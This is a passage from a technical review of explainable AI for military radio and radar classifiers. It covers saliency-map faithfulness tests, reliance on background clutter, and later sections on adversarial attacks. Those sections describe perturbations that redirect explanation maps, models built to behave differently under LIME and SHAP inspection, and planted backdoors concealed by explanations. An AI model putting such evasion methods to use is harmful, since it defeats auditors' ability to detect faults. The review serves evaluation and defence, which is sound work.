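Another option is to classify signals without neural networks. *G-AMC* (Yu, Chen and Kuo, 2026) calculates 1,730 features of each signal, such as histograms of its amplitude and phase, and passes a selection of them to small decision trees. A first group of trees sorts the signal into a broad family, such as frequency or phase modulation, and further trees identify the exact type. On 24 modulations at 20 dB, the system was 83.3% accurate, compared with 95.0% for the best neural network tested. At 0 dB, the figures were 44.7% and 56.6%.

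The accuracy of the first step matters more for an explanation. At 0 dB, the trees chose the right family 90.3% of the time but the exact type less than half the time. A display could show the family and the exact type separately, so that an operator would know which part of the label to believe. At 20 dB, the family was almost always right, and most of the remaining errors came from high-order types such as 64QAM and 256QAM. Yu and colleagues suggest that 1,024 samples are too few to include enough of the points where these two constellations differ, the same weakness that Huang and colleagues found in short recordings.

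Their newer system, in *Automatic Modulation Classification via Green Machine Learning* (Yu, Chen and Kuo, 2026), links each sample to its neighbours in time and on the constellation, then measures the shape of the resulting graph. It also estimates how noisy the signal is and gives more weight to classifiers trained on similar noise. These are its results on 11 modulations, beside the best of four neural networks in each range:

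| Signal-to-noise ratio | Transparent pipeline | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|
| −20 to −2 dB | 43.4% | 36.9% |
| 0 to 18 dB | 88.8% | 93.4% |
| All levels | 66.1% | 64.7% |

So there was no fixed price for transparency. The pipeline was better in heavy noise and worse in light noise.

An engineer can trace every calculation in the system, which is why Yu and colleagues call it fully transparent, but an operator may not find it so. Its five classifiers each use 200 rounds of training with one small tree per class, which makes about 11,000 trees in all. The features that ranked highest in importance came from an earlier, simpler model's probabilities for each class, so a list of reasons for "QPSK" might begin with the earlier model also having classified the signal as QPSK. An operator could not trace that result further back during an operation, as a tester could.

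### Explaining which emitter it was

Radar pulse records already consist of named quantities, which makes emitter identification easier to explain. An explanation could show the operator that a label depended mainly on pulse width and the spacing between pulses, and the operator could compare both with a reference library. The weak point is de-interleaving, the earlier step that sorts pulses by radar. Missing pulses, false pulses and overlapping radars make it harder. If the software combines pulses from two radars, the explanation will accurately describe a spacing that no real radar produced.

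Fingerprinting is harder to explain because the evidence is a slight distortion that nobody has a name for. *SEI-SHIELD* (2026) describes the received signal as

r(t) = h(t) × f(x(t)) + n(t),

where x is the ideal signal, f is the distortion from the transmitter's hardware, h is the effect of the path through the air and n is noise. The hardware flaws include an unsteady oscillator, an amplifier that distorts strong signals and a slight imbalance between I and Q. The fingerprint is in f, but a network sees only r, so it may learn to recognise h, which depends on where the transmitter was during the recording.

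A radio classifier can learn the background conditions instead of the emitter, much as a tank classifier can learn the grass instead of the tank. *Generalizable and Interpretable RF Fingerprinting with Shapelet-Enhanced Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on one public dataset an ordinary network identified 76.3% of signals correctly under familiar conditions but only 7.4% under unfamiliar ones. The paper's method explains each answer with shapelets, short pieces of waveform that are typical of a device. The shapelets are at least visible, and different devices matched different combinations of them. On one dataset, nearly all the shapelets matched the signal's I component and few matched its Q component. The paper suggests that the task may have been easy enough to solve from I alone.

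Xiao and colleagues warn that activation maps can make a model look interpretable even when it relies on the wrong feature. They cite *Building Trust in IQ-Based RF Deep Learning Models for Wireless Applications* (Trudeau and Chowdhury, 2025), in which the models relied too heavily on signal power and their performance dropped sharply under realistic conditions. Power depends mostly on a transmitter's distance and power setting, so it is a poor way to identify the transmitter. Xiao and colleagues also point out that such maps can help engineers find this kind of fault. The maps are probably more useful to a tester, who can change the power and run the signal again, than to an operator with a single recording.

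*RF eigenfingerprints, an Efficient RF Fingerprinting Method in IoT Context* takes a simpler approach and describes each device as an average signal plus a weighted mixture of learned waveforms. An expert can plot these waveforms and look for known flaws. The paper identified only one earlier attempt to interpret learned fingerprints. More recently, *Factorized Disentangled Representation Learning for Interpretable Radio Frequency Fingerprint* (2025) tries to separate the factors mixed together in a received signal.

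White and colleagues' BladeSEI dataset, published in November 2026 with Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, could provide a better test of these explanations. It contains pulses from 12 transmitters, each recorded on four receiver channels at once. The recordings were made in three sessions over two days, one of them with the transmitters at altered temperatures. If an explanation highlights different features of the same pulse on different channels, it reflects the receiver. If the features change only when the transmitter's temperature changes, they probably come from the transmitter's hardware but would make an unreliable fingerprint.

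### No sign of tests on electronic-warfare operators

No preprint appears to have tested any of these explanations on electronic-warfare operators, though militaries may have run unpublished trials. Wong and McPherson, Huang and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues all tested software without human participants. It is therefore unknown whether "phase modulated, four symbols" helps an operator more than a coloured constellation, or if either helps more than the label alone.

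The closest study, *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), concerns cyber-attack alerts on drones. Participants reviewed 20 alerts, of which the AI had classified 14 correctly and six wrongly. The researchers made the AI's stated confidence a poor guide to whether it was right so that participants had to consider the explanation. This is a sensible way to study explanations, but the study required participants to have experience with AI, not electronic warfare. The 30% error rate and uninformative confidence scores also gave explanations more opportunity to help than they might have in military use.

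A convincing test would use trained operators and recorded signals, including some from emitters that the classifier had never seen. It would compare operators working alone with operators given only the label, the label and a marked constellation, or the label and named concepts. It would need many decisions, because twenty operators judging 50 signals each would see only about 100 wrong labels in total from a classifier that is right 90% of the time. The researchers should also count errors by their consequences, because mistaking a missile-guidance radar for a navigation radar could lead to the loss of the operators' own ship, while the opposite mistake could lead them to sink a civilian ship.

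## Does a saliency map show what the classifier used?

A heat map centred on a tank can mean that the classifier relied on the tank, or that the software highlights whatever is bright and sharp-edged, regardless of the classifier. Nobody can tell which by looking at the map, so researchers have developed tests of faithfulness, each of which misses some failures.

### Randomising the network

Destroying what a network has learned should change its saliency maps. To test this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the image, and compared the maps at each step with the originals. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct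 labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation did not. This variant of the gradient map discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed the same even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without any training.

With integrated gradients, the signs of the pixel scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, changed almost as soon as the randomisation began. But the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The formula multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the picture remains visible in the map. Someone who looked only at the strength of the colours could accept a map from a partly random network.

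Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong pixels. The results also depend on the task. When *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, also describes the opposite check, in which a tester makes a change that leaves the model's behaviour the same, so any change in the map is a fault.

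### Deleting and restoring pixels

Deletion tests check more directly whether the marked pixels affect the classifier's output. The tester hides parts of the image, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the classifier's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence falls quickly.

Suppose a classifier gives a radar image 0.95 for "T72", mainly because of the ground around the tank. Map A ranks the regions turret, hull, ground, shadow. Map B ranks them ground, turret, hull, shadow. These invented numbers show the confidence as the tester hides the regions in each order:

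| Regions hidden | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Two | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Three | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| All four | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The usual summary is the area under each curve, and lower is better:

A: ¼ × (0.95/2 + 0.85 + 0.75 + 0.15 + 0.10/2) = 0.57

B: ¼ × (0.95/2 + 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10/2) = 0.33

Map B is more faithful, although most people would prefer map A. An insertion test works in reverse, starting with an empty image and restoring the highest-ranked parts first, so a larger area under the curve is better.

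Confidence eventually falls no matter which pixels the tester hides, so the area means little without a comparison. The usual control is to hide pixels in random order. On 200 photographs of hand signs, *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a deletion area of 0.081 for Grad-CAM and 0.211 for a random order, and insertion areas of 0.888 and 0.605, so Grad-CAM clearly found pixels that mattered to that network.

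Some evaluations check instead whether the pixel scores add up to the change in the classifier's score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods designed to add up pass this check automatically. Integrated gradients is one of these methods, so passing the check is not evidence that it gave each pixel the right score.

### Why deletion can mislead

In the example above, confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.40 when the tester blacked out the ground. The network may have relied on the ground, or its confidence may have fallen because it was trained on complete images and a tank surrounded by black was unlike any of them. To test this, the tester could fill the area with grass from an image of a different vehicle. If confidence were then 0.90, it would be more likely that the blacking out had caused the drop and that map B's good result was an artefact of the test.

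Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the filling changes the result of the deletion test. They applied saliency methods to a network for detecting tumours in breast MRI scans and ran the test with four kinds of filling. The table gives the deletion areas for a random order and for the two best methods. Gradient attention rollout is a saliency method for transformers, which process an image as a set of patches.

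| What replaced the hidden patches | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, far darker than any real pixel | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White, far brighter than any real pixel | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| The darkest value in the image | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Nothing: the network skipped the patch | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

When extreme black covered the patches, Grad-CAM did hardly better than chance, because hiding almost anything sharply lowered the network's confidence. When the network skipped the patches instead, Grad-CAM beat a random order by a wide margin. The top two methods also swapped ranks, but the differences were too small to mean much. The network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, so the ranking may not hold for stronger models.

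Skipping patches is the cleanest option, but it works only on transformers. Most of the radar classifiers described so far are convolutional networks, so testers must fill the removed areas with other pixel values.

The choice of classifier also matters. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 maps with a random one on software that detects AI-generated product photographs, using blur as the filling. Twelve maps beat the random one on photographs that AI had partly edited, and eight did on fully generated ones. RISE and occlusion did best, and integrated gradients also passed, but no version of Grad-CAM passed. On an earlier detector, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, none of the maps beat the random one. Replacing the blur with an average colour on that detector changed the sign of the results for one family of methods.

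Grad-CAM passed on hand signs and breast scans but failed on generated photographs, possibly because traces of AI generation are spread over the whole picture, while Grad-CAM highlights a few broad patches. A good result on photographs does not show that a method works on radar images, so a military tester has to repeat the comparison on the network and images in question.

### Retraining without the marked pixels

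Deletion tests can mislead because they give the network images unlike those it was trained on. Retraining avoids this problem. The tester removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on what remains, and measures its accuracy. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels held the useful information. According to Poolpol and colleagues, the benchmark that introduced this test found that several saliency methods performed about as well as a random ranking.

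This test has two weaknesses. Later work showed that filling every gap with the same value can distort the result. If a gap is shaped like a launcher, for example, the new network can recognise the launcher from that shape. The test also measures which pixels a new network needs, not which ones the original used. Suppose a vehicle can be identified by either its turret or its tracks, and the original network uses only the turret. A faithful map would mark the turret, but after its removal a new network would learn the tracks and do just as well, so the map would appear to have failed.

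### Planting a feature whose importance is known

Nobody knows exactly which pixels a network used in a real image, so some researchers build images in which this is known. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes a dataset of circles, squares and triangles placed on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The scenes give no clue to the shape, so any importance a map assigns to them is probably an error. Some shapes are very small, which exposes methods that produce only large blobs. However, a method can succeed on these images and still fail on radar images, which contain speckle and shadows.

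Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, added a translucent watermark to some of their photographs of cats and dogs, 4,800 of each. They trained one group of networks on photographs in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped distinguish the two. A second group was trained with the watermark on half of each, which made it uninformative, and a third was trained without it. The first group learned to use the watermark. Its score for separating the classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative.

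The maps barely differed between networks that had learned the watermark as a clue and networks trained on photographs where it was equally common on cats and dogs. Clark and colleagues tried five methods, including integrated gradients and GradientSHAP, a related method that approximates Shapley values. On watermarked photographs, the marked area received about twice the average importance regardless of how the network was trained. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while the difference in training explained only 2% to 3%.

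The study is slightly less damaging to saliency maps than these figures suggest. Clark and colleagues ignored the signs of the pixel scores, but the signs responded fastest to randomisation in Adebayo and colleagues' test. A watermark can also affect a network without being a useful clue. The third group's performance dropped from 0.90 to 0.87 when watermarks appeared on half the photographs, so maps that highlighted them were partly right. But the second group's performance hardly changed, and its maps still highlighted the watermark. The study did not include Grad-CAM, occlusion or RISE.

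The most worrying result for radar came from reversing the brightness scale so that dark pixels had high values. The pictures contained the same information and the networks performed equally well, but GradientSHAP and one other method gave the bright watermark less importance than before instead of more. Integrated gradients did the same in two of the three groups. This adds to the concern that such methods may highlight a vehicle's metal corners only because they are bright.

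### How far radar classifiers rely on the background

In an often-told story, an army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network does well at first but fails on new photographs, because it has learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. All the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day, and all those without were taken on a cloudy one. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart published this version in 1992, setting it in the early days of neural networks. They called it a legend and named no researchers. Other versions differ in the details, and no record of the experiment seems to have surfaced, so the story is best treated as an anecdote. The evidence from radar is much better documented.

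In the experiments with blacked-out regions described earlier, Belloni and colleagues found that the network relied on the vehicle itself much more for some vehicle types than for others. It recognised 99% of the ZSU anti-aircraft guns from the vehicle alone, and 4% with the vehicle hidden. It recognised 88% of the BRDM2 scout cars with the vehicle hidden, but fewer than 10% with the clutter hidden. Their occlusion maps also showed that, for the BRDM2 and the BTR70 troop carrier, covering the vehicle hurt recognition less than covering the ground around it.

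The BTR70 results also show how unreliable black filling can be. The network recognised 29% of the BTR70s when the researchers hid the vehicle, and 70% when they also hid the shadow. Removing evidence should not make recognition easier, and the shadow was already nearly black. The network was probably responding to the shape or exact darkness of the filled area.

A second network, trained without randomly shifted copies of the images, was 95% accurate, compared with 98% for the first. It seemed to rely more on the background for several vehicles, and its occlusion maps were blurrier. Shifting the training images is an easy precaution, and accuracy alone would not have shown how much it changed what the network used.

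Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, put a number on this reliance. By "non-causality" they mean that a network uses features that go along with a class in the dataset but have nothing to do with the vehicle. They divided each MSTAR image into vehicle, shadow and clutter, and calculated a Shapley value for each region, as in the earlier two-region example. They filled hidden regions with faint random noise instead of black. The share for clutter is

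share = φ(clutter) / (|φ(clutter)| + |φ(vehicle)| + |φ(shadow)|).

For the smallest network the three values were 5.80, 7.19 and 3.16, so clutter's share was 5.80/16.15, or 36%. These are the results for all eight networks, averaged over five runs:

| Network | Weights (millions) | Clutter | Vehicle | Shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 | 36% | 45% | 20% | 95.7% |
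| AM-CNN | 2.6 | 27% | 53% | 20% | 97.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 | 31% | 41% | 28% | 92.8% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.5 | 33% | 38% | 29% | 93.1% |
| MVGGNet | 16.8 | 34% | 33% | 33% | 95.8% |
| ResNet34 | 21.3 | 39% | 35% | 26% | 95.8% |
| ResNet50 | 23.5 | 38% | 36% | 26% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.8 | 50% | 27% | 23% | 98.2% |

The four largest networks, which include the two most accurate in the table, relied more on background clutter than on the vehicle, though the difference was small in two of them. The most accurate network relied on clutter the most, so a buyer who chose by test accuracy would end up with that one.

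Part of the cause is a difference in brightness. Li and colleagues measured how much brighter the vehicle was than the ground around it, in decibels:

SCR = 20 log₁₀(mean brightness of vehicle / mean brightness of clutter)

This signal-to-clutter ratio varied by vehicle type in the same way in the training and test images. The scenes were all flat grassland, but the height, density and moisture of the plants affect the echo. A network could therefore use the echo from the ground to narrow down the vehicle type. For the four types with the lowest ratios, the vehicle's own pixels lowered the smallest network's score for the correct answer.

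To test this explanation, the researchers adjusted the clutter until every image had a ratio between 11 and 14 dB. For example, an image at 15 dB reaches 12 dB if its clutter becomes 10^(3/20), or 1.41, times as bright. Clutter's share fell, but the large networks still relied on clutter. Li and colleagues conclude that these networks had also memorised the texture of the ground.

These shares measure error only roughly. Clutter takes up most of an MSTAR image, so hiding it changes far more pixels than hiding the vehicle does. Belloni and colleagues also point out that some echoes bounce between the vehicle and the ground and appear outside the vehicle's outline, but still carry real information about its shape. Even so, the two studies agree with Shaya's blanking test, and the evidence that networks exploit MSTAR's backgrounds is strong. How much a network trained on operational images would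 exploit backgrounds depends on how varied those images are.

Engineers are still trying to stop classifiers from relying on the background. *Feature Disentanglement Based on Dual-Mask-Guided Slot Attention for SAR ATR Across Backgrounds* (2025) describes a classifier that separates target features from background features, and reports about 2% higher accuracy than other advanced methods on MSTAR and a set of ship images. This may be a better remedy than a heat map because it tries to prevent that reliance.

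### Nine methods on six radar networks

The broadest comparison of saliency methods on radar comes from Bauer and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories. They trained their six networks on simulated images from the SAMPLE dataset and tested them on real ones. They then applied nine methods to 400 real images and scored the maps in four ways. Faithfulness correlation uses many random sets of pixels. For each set S, the software alters those pixels and compares the sum of their importance scores aᵢ with the change in the classifier's score:

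correlation between Σ aᵢ (for pixels i in S) and f(x) − f(x with S altered)

The other measures were how much a map changes when the image changes slightly, how concentrated the map is on a few pixels, and how similar it is to the map for a randomly chosen label.

No method was best overall. Feature ablation, which hides one small block of the image at a time, scored well for faithfulness on all six networks, but that may be partly because the method and the test do almost the same thing. Deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation, appeared faithful only on the two EfficientNets. Most methods were less faithful on MNASNet than on the other networks, but multiplying the gradient by the image was more faithful on MNASNet.

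Plain gradients scored poorly for faithfulness on every network, but their maps were among the most concentrated and so should be easy to read. A developer who chose a method for readability could easily pick them. Bauer and colleagues used default settings throughout. They recommend combining several methods and measures, which is sensible in a laboratory but does little to help an operator who can look at only one map.

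They also noticed that larger networks tended to produce cleaner maps. That may not hold elsewhere, since *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports no consistent benefit from using larger models on ordinary photographs.

### What a map can tell someone verifying a target

A heat map centred on the vehicle shows very little about what the classifier used, though it may reassure an operator checking a "T72" label. MSTAR vehicles are always in the middle of the image, so a blob in the centre would look just as good. When Kuturin and colleagues tried such a blob on edited photographs, it matched the edited area better than the occlusion map did, scoring 0.46 to 0.26, although it made no use of the detector and failed the deletion test.

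Even a faithful map centred on the vehicle may not explain why the classifier chose one label over another. Suppose the hull adds 4.0 to the raw scores for both "T72" and "BMP2", while the ground adds 1.0 to "T72" and 0.2 to "BMP2". The classifier answers "T72", by 5.0 to 4.2, and the whole difference comes from the ground. Yet a faithful map for "T72" gives the hull 80% of the importance, and a faithful map for "BMP2" gives it about 95%.

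Bauer and colleagues repeat a warning from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that a misclassified image can have much the same map as a correctly classified one. Poolpol and colleagues note that plain attention maps, which show which patches a transformer drew on most, are the same for every class. A more useful display would explain the difference between the top two scores. In the example, it would give the hull zero and the ground 0.8, so an operator would see that the vehicle had not determined which label scored higher.

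A map centred on the background, like Wijeratne and colleagues' scattered maps, is a useful warning only if it seldom appears when nothing is wrong, even though it seems more informative. Suppose 10 of every 100 labels rest mainly on the background, and the map marks the background for eight of them. If it also marks the background for 27 of the other 90, only eight of its 35 warnings are correct. If it does so for only five of the 90, eight of its 13 warnings are correct. Nobody knows which case applies to the operator's network unless its maps have been tested for faithfulness.

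Even when a saliency map correctly warns that the classifier relied on the background, the label may still be right. Networks that relied heavily on the background clutter in MSTAR images were right more than 95% of the time, because the test images had the same clutter. The warning matters most when the scene is new, since the background may then lead the classifier to the wrong vehicle.

### Can an imperfect map still expose gross errors?

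Defenders of saliency maps can reply that a map doesn't have to be accurate to be useful. If a network recognises one vehicle type by a marking in the corner of the image, even a rough map should reveal it. In the standard example, researchers discovered from a saliency map that a photograph classifier had learned to recognise horses by a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues question what this example proves, because although the map led to a real fault, their experiment suggests that it would have highlighted a harmless watermark too.

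An imperfect saliency map can still be useful if testers treat it only as the start of an investigation. If the map highlights a marking in the corner of an image, a tester can remove the marking, or move it to images of other vehicles, and see whether the classifier's answers change. A false alarm then wastes only an hour of work. Testers can also average maps over hundreds of images, so that an error affecting a whole class stands out from the noise.

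For a saliency map to reveal an error, the error must also have a location in the image, and if the map is coarse, that location must be well away from the target. Some errors have no location. Kuturin and colleagues' first detector scored 0.9999 out of 1 because the real photographs and the generated ones had arrived in different file formats. When they saved the generated photographs in the format of the real ones, the score fell to 0.7254. The format had left traces in every part of the picture, so a map would have had no region to highlight. The researchers found the error because they distrusted a nearly perfect score and changed the files. A radar classifier could depend in the same way on a processing setting or on the overall brightness of an image.

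An operator with one image and a few minutes can rarely do any of this follow-up work, and so has to guess whether a highlighted patch of ground comes from a fault in the classifier or in the map.

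## Can an adversary make a wrong answer look well explained?

An adversary who can alter the image file or the classifier can make a wrong answer look well explained. Researchers have done both, using photographs and tables of data about people. An enemy in the field will rarely have access to either, but can change the objects the sensor observes. There is much less evidence on that kind of deception.

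### The right label with the wrong map

An adversary may want an operator to reject a correct answer. If a classifier correctly labels a tank but the saliency map highlights the trees beside it, a careful operator may conclude that the label is wrong.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that an adversary can change the explanation for a network's answer without changing the answer. They altered 512 photographs too slightly for a person to notice. The network's labels stayed the same, but the maps of which pixels mattered changed dramatically, whether they were made with plain gradients, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT. Influence methods had the same weakness. On a network that told roses from sunflowers, a slight change to a photograph altered which training images appeared to matter most.

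In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues chose each new explanation map in advance and altered the photograph to produce it. One altered photograph has a map containing the words "this explanation was manipulated". They tested 100 photographs for each of six explanation methods, and no label changed.

The cause is the shape of the network's score. Suppose the score is simply the brightness of the brighter of two pixels:

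f(x) = max(x₁, x₂)

The images (0.501, 0.500) and (0.500, 0.501) both score 0.501, but the gradient assigns all the importance to the first pixel in the first image and to the second pixel in the second. The score has a kink where the two pixels are equal, so a tiny step across it reverses the map. ReLU networks have huge numbers of these kinks. Dombrowski and colleagues describe this as high curvature, meaning that the surface of constant score bends so sharply that a short move along it turns the gradient in a new direction.

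Later attacks need less access or work on newer models. Pesce and Wei (2025), in *eXIAA*, changed maps in a single step using only the model's predictions and explanations, so showing explanations to outsiders can help an attacker. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, redirected the maps of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. The overlap between the most important regions before and after the attack, where 1 means no movement, was about 0.5 on one set of photographs but 0.73 to 0.87 on another, so the attack's strength depends heavily on the images.

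### A wrong label with a convincing map

The more dangerous case is when the classifier labels a bus "truck" and the saliency map looks just as an operator would expect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018), using 1,000 photographs, two networks and four kinds of saliency method. The networks gave the wrong label the researchers had chosen in 96% to 100% of cases, with average confidence of at least 98%.

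The maps also stayed close to those of the original photographs. For an explanation method that searches for the most important region, the overlap with the original map was 0.65, compared with 0.21 after an ordinary attack that ignored the explanation. An operator might have noticed the ordinary attack from its strange map, but probably would not have noticed this one.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness to a gap between the classifier and its explanation, which describes only part of the classifier's behaviour. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, while a class activation map for it may have only 49 cells. By a rough count, an adversary who wants a particular label and a particular map has many thousands more numbers to adjust than cells to match. The researchers had full access to the network and the explanation software, which an enemy would seldom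 have.

### A classifier that hides what it uses

A supplier may want a weak classifier to pass inspection, or someone may tamper with it before delivery. LIME and SHAP are vulnerable because they rely on altered inputs, many of which look nothing like real data. A model can therefore behave one way on real cases and another during an inspection.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models designed to deceive both explanation methods, using tables of data about people. One model used only race to predict which defendants in a Florida county would reoffend, but switched to irrelevant features when it received the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. They report that neither method flagged race as important for any test case. They did not test images, but occlusion and RISE probably share the weakness, because a radar image with black patches is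 at least as easy to tell from a real one as an artificial table row is.

Gradient methods have a related problem, which *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) sets out mathematically. Suppose two pixels are always equally bright in real images. Models that compute f = x₁ and f = 10x₂ − 9x₁ then give identical scores on every real image, so ordinary accuracy tests cannot tell them apart, but their gradients credit different pixels. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) describes training models to produce misleading class activation maps and offers a new kind of map designed to resist this.

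Choosing a classifier with built-in explanations doesn't remove the risk. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) took a network that recognises bird species by comparing parts of an image with stored prototypes, and replaced the prototypes with pieces of cars. The best version was still 85.7% accurate, compared with 87.2% before. The 1997 radar system would have failed after such a swap, because it compared the pictures directly. The bird network instead compares lists of numbers it computes from the pictures, and these can match even when the pictures look nothing alike.

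Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in medical classifiers, so that a hidden trigger changed the label and the explanation concealed the trigger. They argue that concept bottleneck models would be harder to manipulate, because people can compare a named concept with the image. Finding backdoors is mainly a job for testers before deployment.

A supplier may not need to alter the model. Several counterfactuals can be valid for the same answer, and *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) warns that a provider can show whichever one suits it. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review of the field, a model's behaviour can stay hidden as long as auditors rely on post hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model. A military buyer should therefore ask for access to the classifier and run its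 own tests on real images.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) introduces AXE, a promising check that avoids artificial inputs. It tests whether the features that an explanation ranks highest can predict the model's answers from similar real cases. When *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated Slack and colleagues' attack, AXE always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. That result also comes from tabular data, not images.

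### What carries over to the battlefield

Most of these attacks adjust individual pixels, so an enemy would have to break into the radar's processing system. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, a study with the US Army Research Laboratory, consider such a break-in hardly feasible. They think an enemy is more likely to attach reflecting objects, called scatterers, to a vehicle. They tested this only in software, by adding simulated scatterers to MSTAR images. With three scatterers per image, the accuracy of three classifiers fell from 97–98% to 8–17%.

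Other attacks described as physical have also been tested only digitally so far. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulates reflectors and reports that 99.2% of attacks succeeded when the attacker knew the viewing angles, but only 37.0% when the attacker had planned with images taken 90° apart. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) proposes a form of jamming and tests it on an existing set of ship images. None of these studies put an altered vehicle in front of a real radar, so they show only what might be possible. They also aimed to change the label, not the explanation. Controlling both would presumably be harder when the viewing angle is unknown.

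Armies have long used physical decoys, such as the inflatable tanks of the Second World War, and a decoy doesn't have to exploit any flaw in a network. If it copies a tank's real features well enough, the classifier will label it a tank and the explanations will support that label. The saliency map will highlight the turret, the most similar training images will show tanks, and a concept model will list "has a turret". These explanations can be perfectly faithful to how the model reached its answer even though there is no tank on the ground.

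An operator could easily mistake this agreement for extra evidence. Suppose the operator thinks the object has a 30% chance of being a decoy, and convincing maps appear for 90% of real tanks and 90% of good decoys. After a convincing map, the chance is still 30%. It could change with evidence that the classifier did not use, such as data from another sensor, signs of movement or earlier images of the same place.

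A map centred on the background wouldn't expose a decoy either, because a radar classifier can also produce such a map for a real vehicle, as in *SRAW-Attack* (2026).

### Making maps harder to manipulate

Smoothing the network's kinks makes it harder to change an explanation map without changing the label. In the two-pixel example, software could add random noise to many copies of the image and average their gradients. If the noise were much larger than the 0.001 difference between the pixels, each pixel would get about half the importance in both images.

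Dombrowski and colleagues get a similar effect by replacing each kink with a gentle curve when they calculate the map. They prove that, between images p and q with the same score,

change in map ≤ β × C × distance(p, q),

where β sets how sharp the curves are, C depends on the network's weights, and the distance runs along the surface of constant score. The map in this formula is the gradient scaled to length 1. A smaller β therefore limits how far an adversary can move it. This takes one forward and one backward pass, while averaging over noisy copies usually takes 10 to 50 of each. They also tested an attacker who knew about the smoothing and targeted the smoothed map. The maps were still much harder to manipulate than ordinary ones, though not immune.

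Smoothing a saliency map does not correct a wrong label. The usual defence against wrong labels is adversarial training, in which the network learns from deliberately altered images. *ARMOR* (2026) applies it to radar. But *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that adversarial training can make the maps less stable under changes that don't affect the prediction, and that adding a smoothing step inside the network improved stability. Engineers who harden a radar classifier should therefore retest its maps.

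Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, offer a mathematical guarantee. Their software makes 100 noisy copies of an image, computes a map for each, and records whether each pixel is among the most important, for example in the top 30%. It certifies a pixel only if the result is consistent enough across the copies, and greys out the rest. With their settings, the certified pixels keep their status, with 99.9% confidence, under any change to the image of total size

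R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ) = 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10.

Here σ is the strength of the noise, τ = 0.75 is the required consistency, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the method, but it covers only very small changes. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.10 could brighten one pixel by a tenth of the full range. A reflector that turned a single dark pixel fully bright would make a change ten times as large.

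RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network layer by layer, did best overall among 12 methods. Certifying a RISE map with 500 masks would take about 50,000 runs of the classifier. A stable map can also be useless. Plain gradients calculated at one network's last layer were very stable but produced nearly the same grid pattern every time.

Comparing several explanation methods is another possible defence. Zhang and colleagues found that an image altered to mislead one type of method often failed to mislead a different type. But an attacker who knew which methods the operator used could target all of them. Bauer and colleagues' radar comparison also showed that methods can produce different explanation maps for unaltered images, so disagreement alone is weak evidence of an attack.

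### Explanations as attack detectors

Ye and colleagues combine an uncertainty estimate with a saliency map. They use a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight is a range of plausible values instead of a single number. The software classifies the image many times, drawing new weights each time, and calculates

uncertainty = H(average of the answers) − average of H(each answer).

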